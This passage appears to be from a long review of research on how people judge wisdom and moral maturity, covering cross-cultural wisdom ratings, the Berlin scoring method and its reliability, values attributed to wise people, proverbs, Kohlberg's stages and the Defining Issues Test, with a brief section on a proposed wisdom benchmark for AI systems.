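The 16 samples were convenience samples, meaning the researchers took whoever they could reach. They sampled students in the United States, Canada, Ecuador and Peru, and broader groups elsewhere, including Meitei speakers in India and speakers of three languages in South Africa. The researchers sorted the samples into eight cultural regions. The title gives twelve countries, but the table of samples lists eleven.

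They then looked for groups of characteristics that rose and fell together, and found two. The first, which they called reflective orientation, covers thinking before acting, thinking logically, controlling one's emotions and applying past experience. The second, socio-emotional awareness, covers caring about others' feelings, attending to their perspectives and recognizing that one might be wrong.

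Ratings of wisdom correlated more strongly with reflective orientation (r = 0.47) than with socio-emotional awareness (r = 0.23). In a model that included both, the effect of socio-emotional awareness turned negative, meaning that when participants saw two people as equally reflective, they tended to rate the more caring one as slightly less wise. For example, they saw the scientist and the teacher as about equally reflective and the teacher as more caring, but rated the scientist as wiser. Caring raised wisdom ratings only for highly reflective people, so the highest ratings went to those who scored well on both dimensions.

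The negative effect was significant in five of the eight regions. I would not rely on it heavily, because the two dimensions are so closely related that the effect depends on the few cases, such as the scientist and the teacher, where they differ. The positive effect of reflective orientation on wisdom ratings appeared in all eight regions and is much more secure.

### One good impression or two separate judgments?

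The two dimensions correlated at 0.69. Rudnev and colleagues suggest that this may partly be a halo effect, in which a good overall impression of someone raises every rating of that person. A participant who admires doctors may say that the doctor thinks more logically, listens better and controls her temper, without considering each question separately.

The correlation between how reflective and how caring someone seemed ranged from 0.33 in Morocco and 0.41 in South America to 0.84 in China and 0.88 in India. The same two dimensions appear in Morocco and India, but in India how reflective someone seemed strongly predicted how caring they seemed, while Moroccan participants treated the two as largely separate.

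Three of the 16 items in the final model also changed meaning across regions. The researchers had to let these items relate differently to the dimensions in different regions, so measurement invariance was only partial. Treating the other 13 items as equivalent lowered their main index of fit, where 1 is perfect, by 0.010. Treating all 16 as equivalent would have lowered it by 0.021. The most problematic item for wisdom research is "consider someone else's perspective". In China, it was positively related to socio-emotional awareness and negatively related to reflective orientation. In India, it was positively related to reflective orientation and almost unrelated to socio-emotional awareness. Chinese participants may take the item to describe someone considerate, while Indian participants may take it to describe someone thorough.

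Participants in different regions nevertheless ranked the ten individuals in much the same order. On reflective orientation, the average correlation between regions was 0.97, with the doctor and the scientist ranked highest and the 12-year-old lowest. On socio-emotional awareness, the average correlation was 0.81, with the fair person and the teacher near the top. The 75-year-old scored well on both.

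The correlation of 0.97 compares averages over hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that individuals nearly all agree. If two individuals' ratings correlated at only 0.10, the average of 300 such people would still have a reliability of 0.97 by the Spearman–Brown formula. Including a child among the ten also makes a high correlation easier to reach, since almost everybody will rank a 12-year-old below a doctor. People with higher social status consistently scored higher on reflective orientation, which the researchers compare to an old finding in sociology that countries rank the prestige of occupations similarly. Some of the agreement about who is wise may therefore come from agreement about which jobs are good.

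One explanation the researchers offer for the greater variation in socio-emotional awareness is that local norms govern what counts as caring behavior more than what counts as logic. A doctor who tells a patient's family the bad news before telling the patient is considerate in some places and negligent in others. Judgments about values probably resemble this dimension more than the other, because most disputes over values concern how people should treat each other.

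Participants also rated themselves lower than most of the other individuals on reflective orientation, but higher than most on socio-emotional awareness. Someone who thinks a scientist reasons better than she does but cares less about people may take the scientist's advice about a mortgage but not about her marriage.

### What "wise" means in China and the West

Earlier research had suggested larger differences. Rudnev and colleagues cite Takahashi and Overton as evidence that Westerners stress cognitive qualities when they define wisdom, but they also cite Glück and Bluck as evidence that Westerners stress socio-emotional qualities too. The contrast between a cognitive Western view of wisdom and a socio-emotional Eastern one was therefore already in doubt.

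*Thin-Slice Measurement of Wisdom* (Hu, Ferrari and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier study in which 100 Chinese adults, 50 in their twenties and 50 aged between 60 and 84, named wise people and then defined wisdom in their own words. Their answers covered five themes. Three would be familiar to most Western readers: thinking hard about the world and oneself, putting the results into practice, and working with others for everyone's good. The fourth was a positive mindset, meaning the will to overcome hardship and improve oneself. The fifth was "spirituality of disengagement", or stepping back from worldly concerns.

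Western questionnaires have not worked well in other cultures either. The American sociologist Monika Ardelt's wisdom scale has cognitive, reflective and affective dimensions. When other researchers gave it to young Chinese adults, they found four dimensions instead, including non-resentment and "non-dualistic thinking". Hu and colleagues surveyed another 97 people and found neither the original three dimensions nor these four.

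The source of the 19 characteristics in the twelve-country study helps reconcile it with these results. The researchers wrote them to follow a model that wisdom researchers had already agreed on, with some additions. Participants could show that they used the list similarly, but could not add to it. One of the 19, "disengage from the situation and let it unfold as it does", is close to the fifth Chinese theme. The researchers dropped it from the main analysis because it fitted neither dimension and described inaction. They report that the main results barely change when all 19 items are included. But with only one item to represent it, an idea of wisdom that many Chinese participants had volunteered could not have shown up as its own dimension. The researchers conclude only that there are at least two dimensions.

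Lay people across these samples agree fairly well that a wise person thinks before acting and has learned from experience. This agreement is little help in judging which choice is wiser for the woman choosing a career, because a reflective woman could obey her parents or follow her own judgment, and none of the 19 characteristics implies one choice over the other.

### How trained judges mark an answer

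Answers give judges more information than a one-line description of a doctor. The best-known method for scoring them is the Berlin wisdom paradigm, which Paul Baltes and his colleagues developed. It treats wisdom as expertise in the conduct and meaning of life. A participant thinks aloud about a problem, such as what people might consider and do when they look back and realise they have not achieved what they once planned. Judges then score the transcript on five criteria.

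For the career chooser, the criteria of factual and procedural knowledge would roughly mean knowing how families and careers tend to go and knowing ways to handle the decision, such as how to raise it with her parents. Life-span contextualism would mean considering her age and theirs. Value relativism would mean recognising that people have different priorities. Managing uncertainty would mean admitting that nobody can know how the choice will turn out, and planning accordingly.

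Newer methods score what psychologists call wise reasoning. In *Social class and wise reasoning about interpersonal conflicts*, people in Michigan read real letters to the advice columnist "Dear Abby" about conflicts between siblings, friends and spouses, then talked about how things might develop. In related studies, participants give advice on a dilemma. Judges in *Stronger resting-state neural oscillations associated with wiser advising* scored this advice on humility about one's own knowledge, flexibility in considering different circumstances, and reasoning from other people's perspectives. *Resting state default mode network is associated with wise advising* used the same three criteria, each on a scale from 0 to 4.

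Glück, König and colleagues (2013), in *How to measure wisdom*, report how closely individual judges agreed when using the Berlin method. Ten trained students scored 94 Austrians' answers from 1 to 7, with two students on each criterion. The two students' scores correlated at 0.72 for procedural knowledge but only 0.47 for life-span contextualism. Most other studies report the reliability of two judges' average score, which is higher than that of a single judge. The last column of the table uses the Spearman–Brown formula to convert those figures to single-judge reliability.

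| Source | What judges scored | Published figure | What the figure describes | One judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glück and colleagues | Five Berlin criteria | 0.47 to 0.72 | One judge against another | 0.47 to 0.72 |
| Hu and colleagues | Five Berlin criteria, one problem | Above 0.60 | Average of two judges | Above 0.43 |
| *Resting state default mode network is associated with wise advising* | Three criteria, four dilemmas | 0.63 to 0.92 | Average of two judges | 0.46 to 0.85 |
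| *Stronger resting-state neural oscillations associated with wiser advising* | Three criteria | Above 0.82 | Sum of two judges | Above 0.69 |

Glück and colleagues also report a reliability of 0.85 for the total Berlin score. That figure is calculated as if the ten ratings were ten questions in a test, so it mixes agreement between judges with agreement between criteria. It corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.36 between any two of the ten ratings. So even after training, one judge's ratings of wise answers predict another's moderately well, and on some criteria rather poorly.

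### How much of the agreement comes from the manual?

Researchers train judges to agree with each other. In *Resting state default mode network is associated with wise advising*, the two judges practised on sample transcripts until their scores matched closely before scoring the real ones. Under the Berlin method, each judge looks for one feature, such as an awareness of uncertainty, and the researchers add up the scores, so no judge has to decide how wise an answer is. Two judges can agree that an answer mentions uncertainty even if they disagree about what to tell the career chooser.

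The manual can also settle a disputed question in advance. Glück and colleagues illustrate value relativism with an idealised answer about a couple who disagree over work and family. The speaker concludes that neither of them is ever "right". A devout man who argues carefully that a daughter owes her parents obedience will score low on this criterion. The judges may agree on that score even if one of them shares his view.

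Hu and colleagues came closest to testing how much wisdom scores depend on the scoring manual. Thirty Chinese students spoke to a camera as if advising a friend who dreams of being a singer but sings badly and is no longer young. Ten graduate students scored the videos on the Berlin criteria, and ten others scored them on criteria taken from the five Chinese themes. The two total scores correlated at 0.73, which is evidence that both panels were responding to something in the answers, since their instructions differed.

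The correlation rose to 0.87 when the researchers removed one Chinese criterion, the positive mindset. Answers that urged the friend to strive for his dream scored high on this criterion but tended to score lower on Berlin criteria such as life-span contextualism (r = −0.47) and value relativism (r = −0.40). The researchers concluded that a positive mindset may not be a valid part of Chinese wisdom, although Chinese adults had named it when asked what wisdom is. The two sets of criteria conflicted over a question of values, whether it is wiser to encourage a hopeless singer or to talk him out of it. The higher correlation measures their agreement with that conflict left out.

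The same judges could not agree on a second problem, in which a teacher feels that life is meaningless because he never realised his dream. For most criteria, both Berlin and Chinese, agreement was too low to calculate a score. The researchers suspect that students have no experience of advising a teacher and may think it improper. So training with a manual and a practice video may not be enough for judges to agree when the problem is unfamiliar. Student judges also failed to agree about disengagement in the advice to the singer, but two men in their thirties, a professor and an editor, then agreed well (0.83 for their average). That is only two people, but Glück and colleagues also suspect that middle-aged academics judge more consistently than students.

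Hu and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which judges had no manual and rated answers by their own understanding of wisdom. The judges' ratings closely matched the scores on the Berlin criteria, which suggests that the criteria capture a good part of what educated people already mean by a wise answer. This is weaker evidence about everyone else, since the judges in this research are mostly students and academics.

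Wisdom scores can also be checked against people's opinions of who is wise. Of the 94 Austrians whose answers Glück and colleagues had scored, 47 had been nominated as wise by people who knew them. The nominees averaged 3.17 on the Berlin scale, against 2.62 for a comparison group of similar age and sex. Given the spread of scores, a randomly chosen nominee would outscore a randomly chosen comparison participant about 65% of the time. Education and vocabulary explained part of the difference, and what remained was not quite statistically significant. Nominators and the judges who read the transcripts seem to notice different things, though some nominators hardly knew their nominees.

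### What wisdom researchers agree on

Wisdom researchers have tried to agree on what wisdom involves. In an expert survey that *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* draws on, researchers rated 53 characteristics from 1 to 9 by how important each is to wisdom. Concern for the common good and tolerance of other people's values were among the characteristics they associated most closely with wisdom.

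In 2020 Igor Grossmann and colleagues proposed a "common wisdom model" with two parts. The first is moral grounding, which means balancing one's own interests with those of others, pursuing truth and aiming at the common good. The second is sound metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. This includes considering the context, taking several perspectives, weighing short-term and long-term effects, reflecting, and knowing the limits of one's knowledge.

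The items on this list are hard to object to, which is one reason to doubt that agreement on them means much. Two researchers can both endorse "oriented toward the common good" while one thinks strong families serve it best and the other thinks free individuals do. The list also includes little about emotion. In 2022, Glück and Weststrate proposed a rival synthesis, the integrative model, in which calm emotions and care for others help determine whether people can use their wisdom in a crisis. The agreement is also not fully independent, because Ardelt and Weststrate co-authored the common model, and one of the theories it combines is Ardelt's.

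Researchers' tests of wisdom show less agreement. When Glück and colleagues gave four established measures to the same people, all the scores were positively related, but mostly weakly. The Berlin score correlated with three self-report questionnaires at between 0.23 and 0.30. Two of those questionnaires, Ardelt's scale and the Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale, correlated with each other at just 0.26. If all four were used to find the wisest tenth of a town, each would pick out a rather different group. Measurement error explains some of this, but the scales are reliable enough that most of the difference must lie in what they measure.

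### A test of wisdom for AI

The common model has since become a starting point for AI research. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should build wisdom into AI systems and test for it. Grossmann is one of the two lead researchers, and according to the University of Waterloo's *How to make wise AI systems*, the paper has appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*.

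They propose giving AI systems new, detailed versions of the dilemmas that psychologists use with people, including some that an AI agent might face, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. Human judges would score the systems' reasoning on criteria fixed in advance. Other models could do the scoring if their scores matched the human judges' scores.

If a single human judge has a reliability of 0.46, the low end for wise advising, a benchmark would need about eleven judges per answer to reach a reliability of 0.90. Using models instead would be cheaper, but if models and people follow the same manual, agreement between them shows only that both can apply it.

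Because people disagree about whose values an AI should have, and today's values may look mistaken later, Johnson and colleagues would align AI to good reasoning strategies "rather than to the 'right' values". These strategies include seeking other perspectives and deferring to those who know more. The researchers mention deferring to elders as folk wisdom, and say that a wise person notices when such a rule conflicts with another and selects the better one for the situation. The career chooser faces this conflict, so judges could agree that she thought about it admirably and still disagree about whether she chose well.

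### The values people attribute to the wise

A more direct approach is to ask people which values wise people hold, as Glück, Gussnig and Schrottenbacher (2019) did in Austria in *Wisdom and value orientations*. In 2008, not long after the death of Jörg Haider, the right-wing nationalist governor of Carinthia, their team had asked the public in that province to nominate wise people. Some of the nominees had been close to Haider. The researchers would never have called these people wise, and they began to wonder whether everyone imagines wise people as sharing their own values.

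They were also responding to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who had argued that moral psychologists mistook their own liberal concern with care and justice for morality as a whole. Wisdom researchers might have made the same mistake when they listed tolerance as part of wisdom.

Participants filled in a questionnaire about their values, then filled it in again as a wise person would. The questionnaire uses Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, in which benevolence is care for one's own group and universalism is concern for all people and for nature. The researchers subtracted each participant's average rating from their rating of each value, so a positive score means the participant rated that value above their average.

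In one study, researchers split 187 people into halves by how much they held each value. The half that valued benevolence less scored 0.17 on it for themselves and 1.04 for an ideally wise person, while the other half scored 1.22 and 1.48. The gap between the halves was smaller for the wise person. Some narrowing is expected when researchers split people by a noisy score and then measure something related, but that cannot explain why both halves gave the wise person more benevolence than they gave themselves. Both halves also gave the wise person more universalism and less power than they gave themselves. People do not seem to simply assume that a wise person shares their values.

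The largest of the studies had 356 participants, most of whom gave their political orientation. The table shows the average scores for participants themselves and then for the wise person they imagined.

| Value | Left-wing (141) | Centre (137) | Right-wing (42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 0.88 → 1.26 | 0.55 → 0.83 | 0.32 → 0.48 |
| Benevolence | 0.80 → 1.24 | 0.61 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.71 |
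| Self-direction | 0.85 → 0.95 | 0.65 → 0.76 | 0.53 → 0.67 |
| Respect for traditions | 0.38 → 0.98 | 0.11 → 0.47 | −0.55 → 0.17 |
| Security | −0.20 → −0.30 | 0.25 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.33 |
| Conformity | −0.67 → −0.63 | −0.33 → −0.27 | −0.23 → −0.17 |
| Achievement | −0.39 → −1.42 | −0.47 → −1.05 | −0.23 → −0.51 |

Glück and colleagues stress that benevolence, universalism and self-direction were the top three values of the wise person in every group. This holds except on the left, where respect for traditions came just ahead of self-direction. Right-wing participants ranked security first among their own values but fourth among the wise person's. So people who disagree about politics have broadly similar ideas of what wise people care about most.

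Left-wing and right-wing participants differ more over how much the wise care about each value. The gap between the two groups on universalism was 0.57 for their own values and 0.79 for those of the wise person. On achievement it grew from 0.16 to 0.91, because left-wing participants imagined the wise as almost indifferent to success and right-wing participants did not. An earlier study of 160 students found narrower gaps for the wise person than for the participants themselves on both tradition and concern for others, but it had only 23 right-wing participants. The larger study does not support the idea that people set aside their politics when they think about wisdom.

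These answers also bear on the career chooser. Conformity, in Schwartz's scheme, covers keeping rules and not upsetting others, so it is the closest value to "do what my parents wish". All three groups imagined a wise person who gives self-direction more weight than conformity, by 1.6 points on the left and 0.8 on the right. These are averages, so some individuals may well have reversed the order, and all the participants lived in or around one prosperous European country. They also described someone who is already wise. A person may think that the wise care little about achievement and still doubt that a 22-year-old grows wiser by giving up her ambitions.

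It is much less clear whether wise people hold these values. Glück and colleagues compared people's own values with their scores on six measures of wisdom. Ardelt's scale, which includes compassion, was significantly related to six of the ten values. The Berlin score and two other measures were related to none after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The Berlin comparison had only about half as many participants, so it could easily have missed a modest relationship. The researchers also suspect that each measure reflects its creators' idea of wisdom, so they consider lay people's ideas the stronger evidence on how wisdom and values are connected.

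### What proverbs recommend

Proverbs record advice that no psychologist designed. In *Proverbs As A Window On Collective Prescriptions*, Lejarraga, Wulff and Hertwig (2026) gathered 49,528 proverbs from seven English-language collections, two of which were international. An AI model, Gemma 3, rated whether each proverb gives guidance on how to act and which side it takes on nine questions, such as whether to take risks or be cautious. The model classed 67% as giving guidance.

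These proverbs generally favor caution over risk, the long term over the short term, honesty over deception, and kindness over malice. They somewhat favor suspicion over trust. Their advice is roughly balanced between cooperation and competition, and between equality and hierarchy. Autonomy versus compliance was one of the most divided pairs, and both the model and the human raters found a marked split there.

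Only two research assistants checked the model's ratings, on a sample of 500 proverbs. The model agreed with their average better than they agreed with each other, but this is easier to achieve because an average is more reliable than one person's ratings. Across the nine questions, the model's overall results correlated with the human ones at 0.74, while the two assistants' results correlated with each other at 0.84. The model also rated the proverbs as leaning towards autonomy, and the assistants did not.

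People agree on honesty and kindness, but the alternatives were deception and malice, which few people hold as values. Judging which of two values is wiser usually means choosing between two good things, and the researchers did not ask whether proverbs put honesty above kindness. Autonomy against compliance is closer to such a choice, since most people see some good in both. Lejarraga and colleagues suggest that proverbs keep both kinds of advice because the better course depends on the circumstances. A daughter whose parents are pushing her into a failing family firm could find a proverb that favors autonomy, one whose parents have spotted her real talent could find a proverb that favors compliance, and each might be right to follow it.

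## Do people rank more developed moral arguments higher?

A daughter might obey her parents because they would otherwise stop paying her rent, because she loves them, or because she thinks families depend on loyalty. Most people would call the first reason less mature than the other two, whatever they think of her choice. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg believed that moral reasons like these develop in a single order, and that people tend to recognise the more developed ones as better. If he was right, people could agree on which moral arguments are more mature while disagreeing about what to do.

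### Six ways to argue about a theft

Kohlberg interviewed people about invented dilemmas. In the most famous one, a woman is dying of cancer, and a druggist in her town has discovered a drug that might save her. He charges $2,000 for it, ten times what it costs him. Her husband, Heinz, can raise only half of that, and the druggist won't lower the price or let him pay the rest later. Heinz breaks into the store and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked people whether Heinz should have done that.

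The answers below follow sample responses in a textbook chapter by Crain (1985), in *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development*.

| Stage | What the person appeals to | An argument about Heinz |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Authority and punishment | He can take it, because he asked first, it isn't a big theft and nobody will punish him. |
| 2 | Self-interest and fair exchange | He should steal it, because his wife may return the favor some day. |
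| 3 | Good motives and relationships | He should steal it, because no husband should sit back and watch his wife die. |
| 4 | Law and social order | He should not steal it, because if everyone broke the law for a good reason there would be chaos. |
| 5 | Rights and the social contract | He should steal it, because her right to live outweighs property, though the judge should still punish him lightly. |
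| 6 | Universal principles of justice | He should steal it, because even the druggist would put life first if he might turn out to be the dying wife. |

Kohlberg called the first two stages pre-conventional, the next two conventional and the last two post-conventional. He classified people by their reasons, not their verdicts. A child at stage 1 is more likely to oppose the theft than to defend it, but "stealing is bad because you get punished" belongs to the same stage as the argument in the table. Kohlberg later stopped scoring stage 6, which became purely theoretical, because he and others could not find people who consistently reasoned that way and his dilemmas did not distinguish it well from stage 5.

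The order of the stages is partly a claim about how people develop over time. In early studies that followed the same teenagers for years, some seemed to skip a stage or slip back. Kohlberg responded by revising his scoring manual and, to some extent, the definitions of the stages. He and his colleagues developed the new manual using seven boys from his original sample, then tested it on 51 others interviewed every three or four years over two decades. None of the 51 skipped a stage, and about 6% showed signs of slipping back. Stage 5 appeared only in the mid-20s and never became common.

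Kohlberg also claimed that each stage is more adequate than the one before it, because it keeps the earlier insights and fits them into a broader view. Someone at stage 4 still understands that Heinz acted out of love, but also asks what would happen if everyone with a good motive broke the law. Klingefjord and colleagues defined "wiser" similarly for their moral graph, in which the new value preserves what was important in the old one.

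If higher stages are more adequate, people might be able to tell. In his 1971 paper *Indoctrination Versus Relativity in Value Education*, Kohlberg claimed that children and adolescents "prefer the highest level of thought they can comprehend". He wrote that they understand every stage below their own, often the next one up, and occasionally the one after that, and that when they understand the next stage, they tend to prefer it to their own.

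### Understanding an argument and liking it

To test this claim, researchers have to measure understanding and preference separately. To measure understanding, they asked participants to restate an argument in their own words, then checked whether the paraphrase kept the reasoning typical of the argument's stage. A boy who restates the stage 5 argument as "he should steal it because he loves her" has turned it into a stage 3 argument, so he has not understood it, even if he rates it highly. To measure preference, they asked participants to rate or compare the arguments.

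Kohlberg's main evidence came from a 1969 study he conducted with James Rest and Elliot Turiel, and Rest published another in 1973. In both, adolescents considered arguments from different stages and, according to Crain, understood the lower-stage ones but disliked them. Nisan and Koriat (1989), in *Moral justification of acts judged to be morally right*, add that participants in the 1969 study rated higher-stage arguments as better and more convincing. They also cite a 1972 experiment by Turiel and Rothman, in which stage 5 arguments influenced children at stage 4 more than stage 3 arguments did.

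Kohlberg wrote that people prefer the highest stage they can comprehend, but Crain writes that they preferred the highest stage they heard, "whether they fully understood it or not". Someone who prefers an argument she cannot restate may sense intuitively that it is better, as Crain suggests, or she may just be impressed by talk of rights and principles.

Kohlberg replied to the second explanation that a child who was responding to impressive wording would not pick the stage just above his own. This reply works only if children prefer that stage to higher ones. If they prefer the highest-stage argument they are offered, as Crain reports, impressive wording could explain their choices.

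In 1984, Lawrence Walker and colleagues criticised the earlier experiments for leaving out some stages and for not ruling out complex language as an explanation for the results. Their own study asked people to compare pairs of statements drawn from five stages. Participants valued the higher-stage statements more, even after the researchers controlled for the difficulty of the wording.

Across these experiments, participants could accurately paraphrase arguments up to one stage above their own. This may be because Kohlberg determined people's stages from the arguments they came up with themselves, and it is easier to follow a good argument than to invent one.

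### Nine reasons, from simplistic to wise

The closest past test of whether people agree about moral maturity is *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task* (Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden, 2001). The researchers asked 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high school students to sort moral arguments by how sophisticated they were. The Dutch students came from two yearly cohorts, and about four fifths were women. The Russian students were in grades 8 and 10 in Moscow and a nearby city.

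Each participant sorted three sets of nine statements. One set gave reasons for Heinz not to steal the drug, another concerned a promise, and the third gave reasons for Heinz to steal the drug and save a life. Each set had one statement for each of stages 1 to 5 and one for each of the four steps in between, such as "3/4". Boom and colleagues adapted the statements from examples in Kohlberg's final scoring manual. All the statements in a set supported the same action, so participants could not rank them by which action they preferred. The researchers also kept the statements in each set to roughly the same length, and found no significant relationship between a statement's stage and the complexity of its sentences.

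Participants sorted the statements from "simplistic, LEAST SENSIBLE" to "high-minded, MOST SENSIBLE, wise", whether or not they agreed with the action. The researchers avoided asking which statement was most moral because Dutch students associate "moral" with old-fashioned precepts. The instruction is close to asking which statement is wiser, but its labels combine several qualities, so a student who thought the simplest reason for keeping a promise was also the most sensible had no obvious place to put it.

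The researchers first calculated how well each person's ranking matched Kohlberg's. For nine statements, the correlation is

r = 1 − Σd² / 120

where d is the difference between the place a participant gave a statement and its place in Kohlberg's order. A perfect match gives 1, a complete reversal gives −1, and random sorting averages 0.

They then used a method called correspondence analysis to find the best-fitting order, whether or not it was Kohlberg's. This method places the nine statements on a line at the positions that give the highest average correlation, without assuming that they are equally far apart. If participants had shared a different order, the statements would have lined up in that order. Two statements that participants could not tell apart would have landed in nearly the same place.

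Boom and colleagues illustrate the method with 50 imaginary people who rank four stages. Of these, 47 put stage 1 at the bottom, but people often swap stages 3 and 4. The best-fitting positions are −1.66 for stage 1 and 0.44, 0.56 and 0.66 for the others, and the maximised correlation is 0.92. The correlation is high mostly because people agree that stage 1 is the worst, so a high maximised correlation is weak evidence that people recognise the whole order.

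| Sample | Average age | Average correlation with Kohlberg's order | Maximised correlation | Positions rose clearly up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian grade 8 (103) | 14 | 0.34 | 0.58 | Stage 3 |
| Russian grade 10 (93) | 16 | 0.42 | 0.66 | Stage 3 |
| Dutch students, 1999 (278) | 21 | 0.53 | 0.62 | Stage 4 |
| Dutch students, 1998 (275) | 23 | 0.59 | 0.68 | Stage 4 |

Kohlberg's order fitted the rankings at least as well as any other, and the two Dutch cohorts placed the statements almost identically. These are impressive results as group averages, but the agreement was mostly about the lower stages. Among the Dutch students, the statements' positions rose steadily up to stage 4 but did not change significantly between stages 4 and 5. Among the Russians, they levelled off after stage 3. Boom and colleagues concluded that participants in the youngest group ranked everything from stage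 2/3 upwards more or less at random.

The averages give little information about how people ranked the upper stages. Someone who placed the three lowest statements correctly and ordered the other six at random would score 0.71 on average, higher than any of the four samples. Real participants misplaced some of the lowest statements and placed some of the higher ones correctly, but people could average a correlation of 0.59 without knowing how to order the most advanced arguments.

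### How much did two students agree?

Boom and colleagues mainly compared participants with Kohlberg, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how much participants agreed with each other. If two Dutch students from the 1998 cohort shared only a tendency towards Kohlberg's order, their rankings of the same set would correlate at about 0.59 × 0.59, or 0.35. For two Russian eighth-graders, the figure would be only about 0.12. Any other shared tastes would raise these estimates. Even at these levels, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that averages over hundreds of people are very stable, which is why the two Dutch cohorts looked so similar.

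Individuals were not very consistent across the three sets either. Only 2 of the 749 participants ranked the stages identically in all three. That is a demanding test, since nine statements can be ordered in 362,880 ways, but the sets also differed on average. The 1998 cohort's rankings correlated with Kohlberg's at 0.64 for the promise and for saving a life, and at 0.49 for the reasons not to steal. For the Russian eighth-graders, the correlation on the reasons not to steal was only 0.25. One stage 3 statement in that set stood out in their rankings, the only statement in the task that appealed to authority and important people.

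In the Dutch results, the one clear exception to Kohlberg's order was stage 4/5, which students placed lower than the neighbouring stages would suggest. Kohlberg had once proposed a "stage 4½" for people who have given up on conventional morality and concluded that everything is relative, but he later said that a better scoring manual made it unnecessary. Boom and colleagues don't explain the low placement, but they say it is a reminder that researchers have long disputed the stage's status.

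They also report that when 47 people ranked statements from six stages in Rest's 1973 study, there was no clear positive result. They blame the small sample, but I doubt that fully explains it. Given how much individuals varied in the 1998 Dutch cohort, 47 of those students would have been enough to estimate the average correlation on any one set to within about 0.09, so a match as strong as theirs would have been easy to see. Rest took his stages from an older version of Kohlberg's theory, and his statements may have been harder to tell apart.

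### Does the rater's own stage matter?

Boom and colleagues expected people to recognise the faults in ways of thinking they had outgrown, but to see little difference between arguments more advanced than their own. To test this, they gave the Russians and the 1998 Dutch cohort a second questionnaire, in which people read answers from stages 1 to 4 and chose the ones closest to what they would say themselves.

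People who scored higher on this questionnaire also sorted the statements in an order closer to Kohlberg's. The average correlation with his order was 0.33 for the 45 people between stages 2 and 3, 0.48 for the 234 around stage 3, and 0.62 for the 163 between stages 3 and 4. Each group placed higher-stage statements clearly higher up to about its own stage, and placed statements beyond that stage at about the same level.

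The groups also differed in age, from an average of 15 in the lowest group to 23 in the highest, and the younger participants were Russian and still at school. Age and education could therefore explain part of the difference. But scores on the two tests were also correlated within single samples, at 0.42 among the Dutch students and 0.33 among the Russian eighth-graders. Some of that correlation may arise because both tests used statements typical of Kohlberg's stages and included the Heinz dilemma.

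This only partly supports Kohlberg's theory. He expected people to prefer arguments from the stage above their own if they understood them, but Boom and colleagues found that people generally ranked those arguments no higher than arguments from their own stage. A panel of ordinary adults might therefore agree that certain arguments are immature but still judge poorly which of the rest is most mature.

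The researchers acknowledge that few undergraduates are likely to be post-conventional thinkers, and that firmer conclusions about the highest stages would require older and more morally mature participants. They also can't rule out psychologist Nicholas Emler's suggestion, discussed in the section on group loyalty, that stages 4 and 5 differ in politics rather than maturity.

### From rankings to a score

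Most later research on moral development uses Rest's Defining Issues Test (DIT), which is quicker and doesn't require an interview. In the original version, participants read six dilemmas, including the one about Heinz. For each dilemma, they rate how important 12 statements are to the decision, then rank the four most important. A statement might be about whether a loving husband would steal, or what rights a society should protect. The University of Alabama's *About the DIT* explains that each statement gives just enough of a line of argument for someone who already thinks that way to fill in the rest.

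The classic measure is the P score, the share of ranking points across all six dilemmas that go to post-conventional statements. A participant's first choice in each dilemma earns four points, her second three, her third two and her fourth one. If only her first and third choices in the Heinz dilemma are post-conventional, they earn six of that dilemma's ten points, or 60%.

A newer index, N2, also depends on how much lower a participant rates statements about personal interests (stages 2 and 3) than post-conventional ones. Two participants with the same rankings can therefore get different N2 scores if one rates self-interest as unimportant and the other rates it nearly as important as rights.

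The DIT includes some statements that sound lofty but mean nothing, to catch participants who choose whatever sounds most impressive. DIT scores also correlate at 0.60 with tests of moral comprehension, so people who prefer post-conventional statements tend to understand moral arguments better.

But a high score doesn't show that the participant has independently confirmed Kohlberg's order, because the scoring assumes it. Someone who carefully concludes that upholding the law is the most important consideration in every dilemma gets a low P score. Rest anchored the top of the scale to professionals in political science and philosophy, who got the highest scores in early research.

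Rest's view of development became looser than Kohlberg's. Thoma (2023) recounts that Rest questioned the strict stage model in the 1970s and that his research group at Minnesota abandoned it. The group now describes people as drawing on several ways of thinking, and sees development as a change in which ones people consider important. A person can therefore get a higher score by giving post-conventional considerations more weight, without leaving stage 4 behind.

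### Do DIT ratings show a stage order?

Researchers can still use DIT answers to test the order of the stages by looking at how people's ratings of different stages relate to each other. Mark Davison, Stephen Robbins and David Swanson did this in 1978, using data from 160 people in four groups. They averaged each participant's importance ratings of the statements from each stage. They then used a method called unfolding, which places people and stages along a line so that people give higher ratings to the stages closest to them. The stages fell along the line in broadly the order Kohlberg had proposed.

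Six years later, Hofmann, Miller and Epstein tried to replicate this result in *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment* (1984). They were wary of the earlier study's oldest group, 25 seminarians and 15 doctoral students in moral philosophy, because people who study moral arguments may respond to them differently for reasons unrelated to age. Hofmann and colleagues recruited 234 people in three equal groups, aged 13 to 16, 17 to 19, and 20 or over. Most of the oldest group were graduate students in education.

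They applied three tests to the scores for six stages: 2, 3, 4, 5A, 5B and 6. The first test was whether ratings of neighbouring stages correlate most strongly, as they should if the stages form an order. This held for some of the lower stages but not at the top. Ratings of stage 6 correlated at 0.30 with ratings of stage 5B, its neighbour, and at 0.44 with ratings of stage 4.

Next, they summarised the correlations with a principal components analysis, which looks for a few patterns in the ratings. A stage order should produce two patterns, with the second running from the lowest stage to the highest. They found only one clear pattern, and all six stages contributed to it. That pattern may mostly reflect that some people rate everything as important and others don't. The second pattern was weak and did not follow the stage order.

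Finally, they placed people and stages on a line by unfolding, as Davison and colleagues had. The positions were −2.56 for stage 2, −0.90 for stage 3, −0.58 for stage 4, −0.54 for stage 5A, −3.44 for stage 5B and 3.45 for stage 6. The stages other than 5B are in the right order, although 4 and 5A are almost in the same place. But 5B, supposedly an advanced form of reasoning, comes below stage 2, which is self-interest. The youngest and oldest groups also had almost identical average positions, 0.03 and 0.02, although the theory predicts that older people should be further along.

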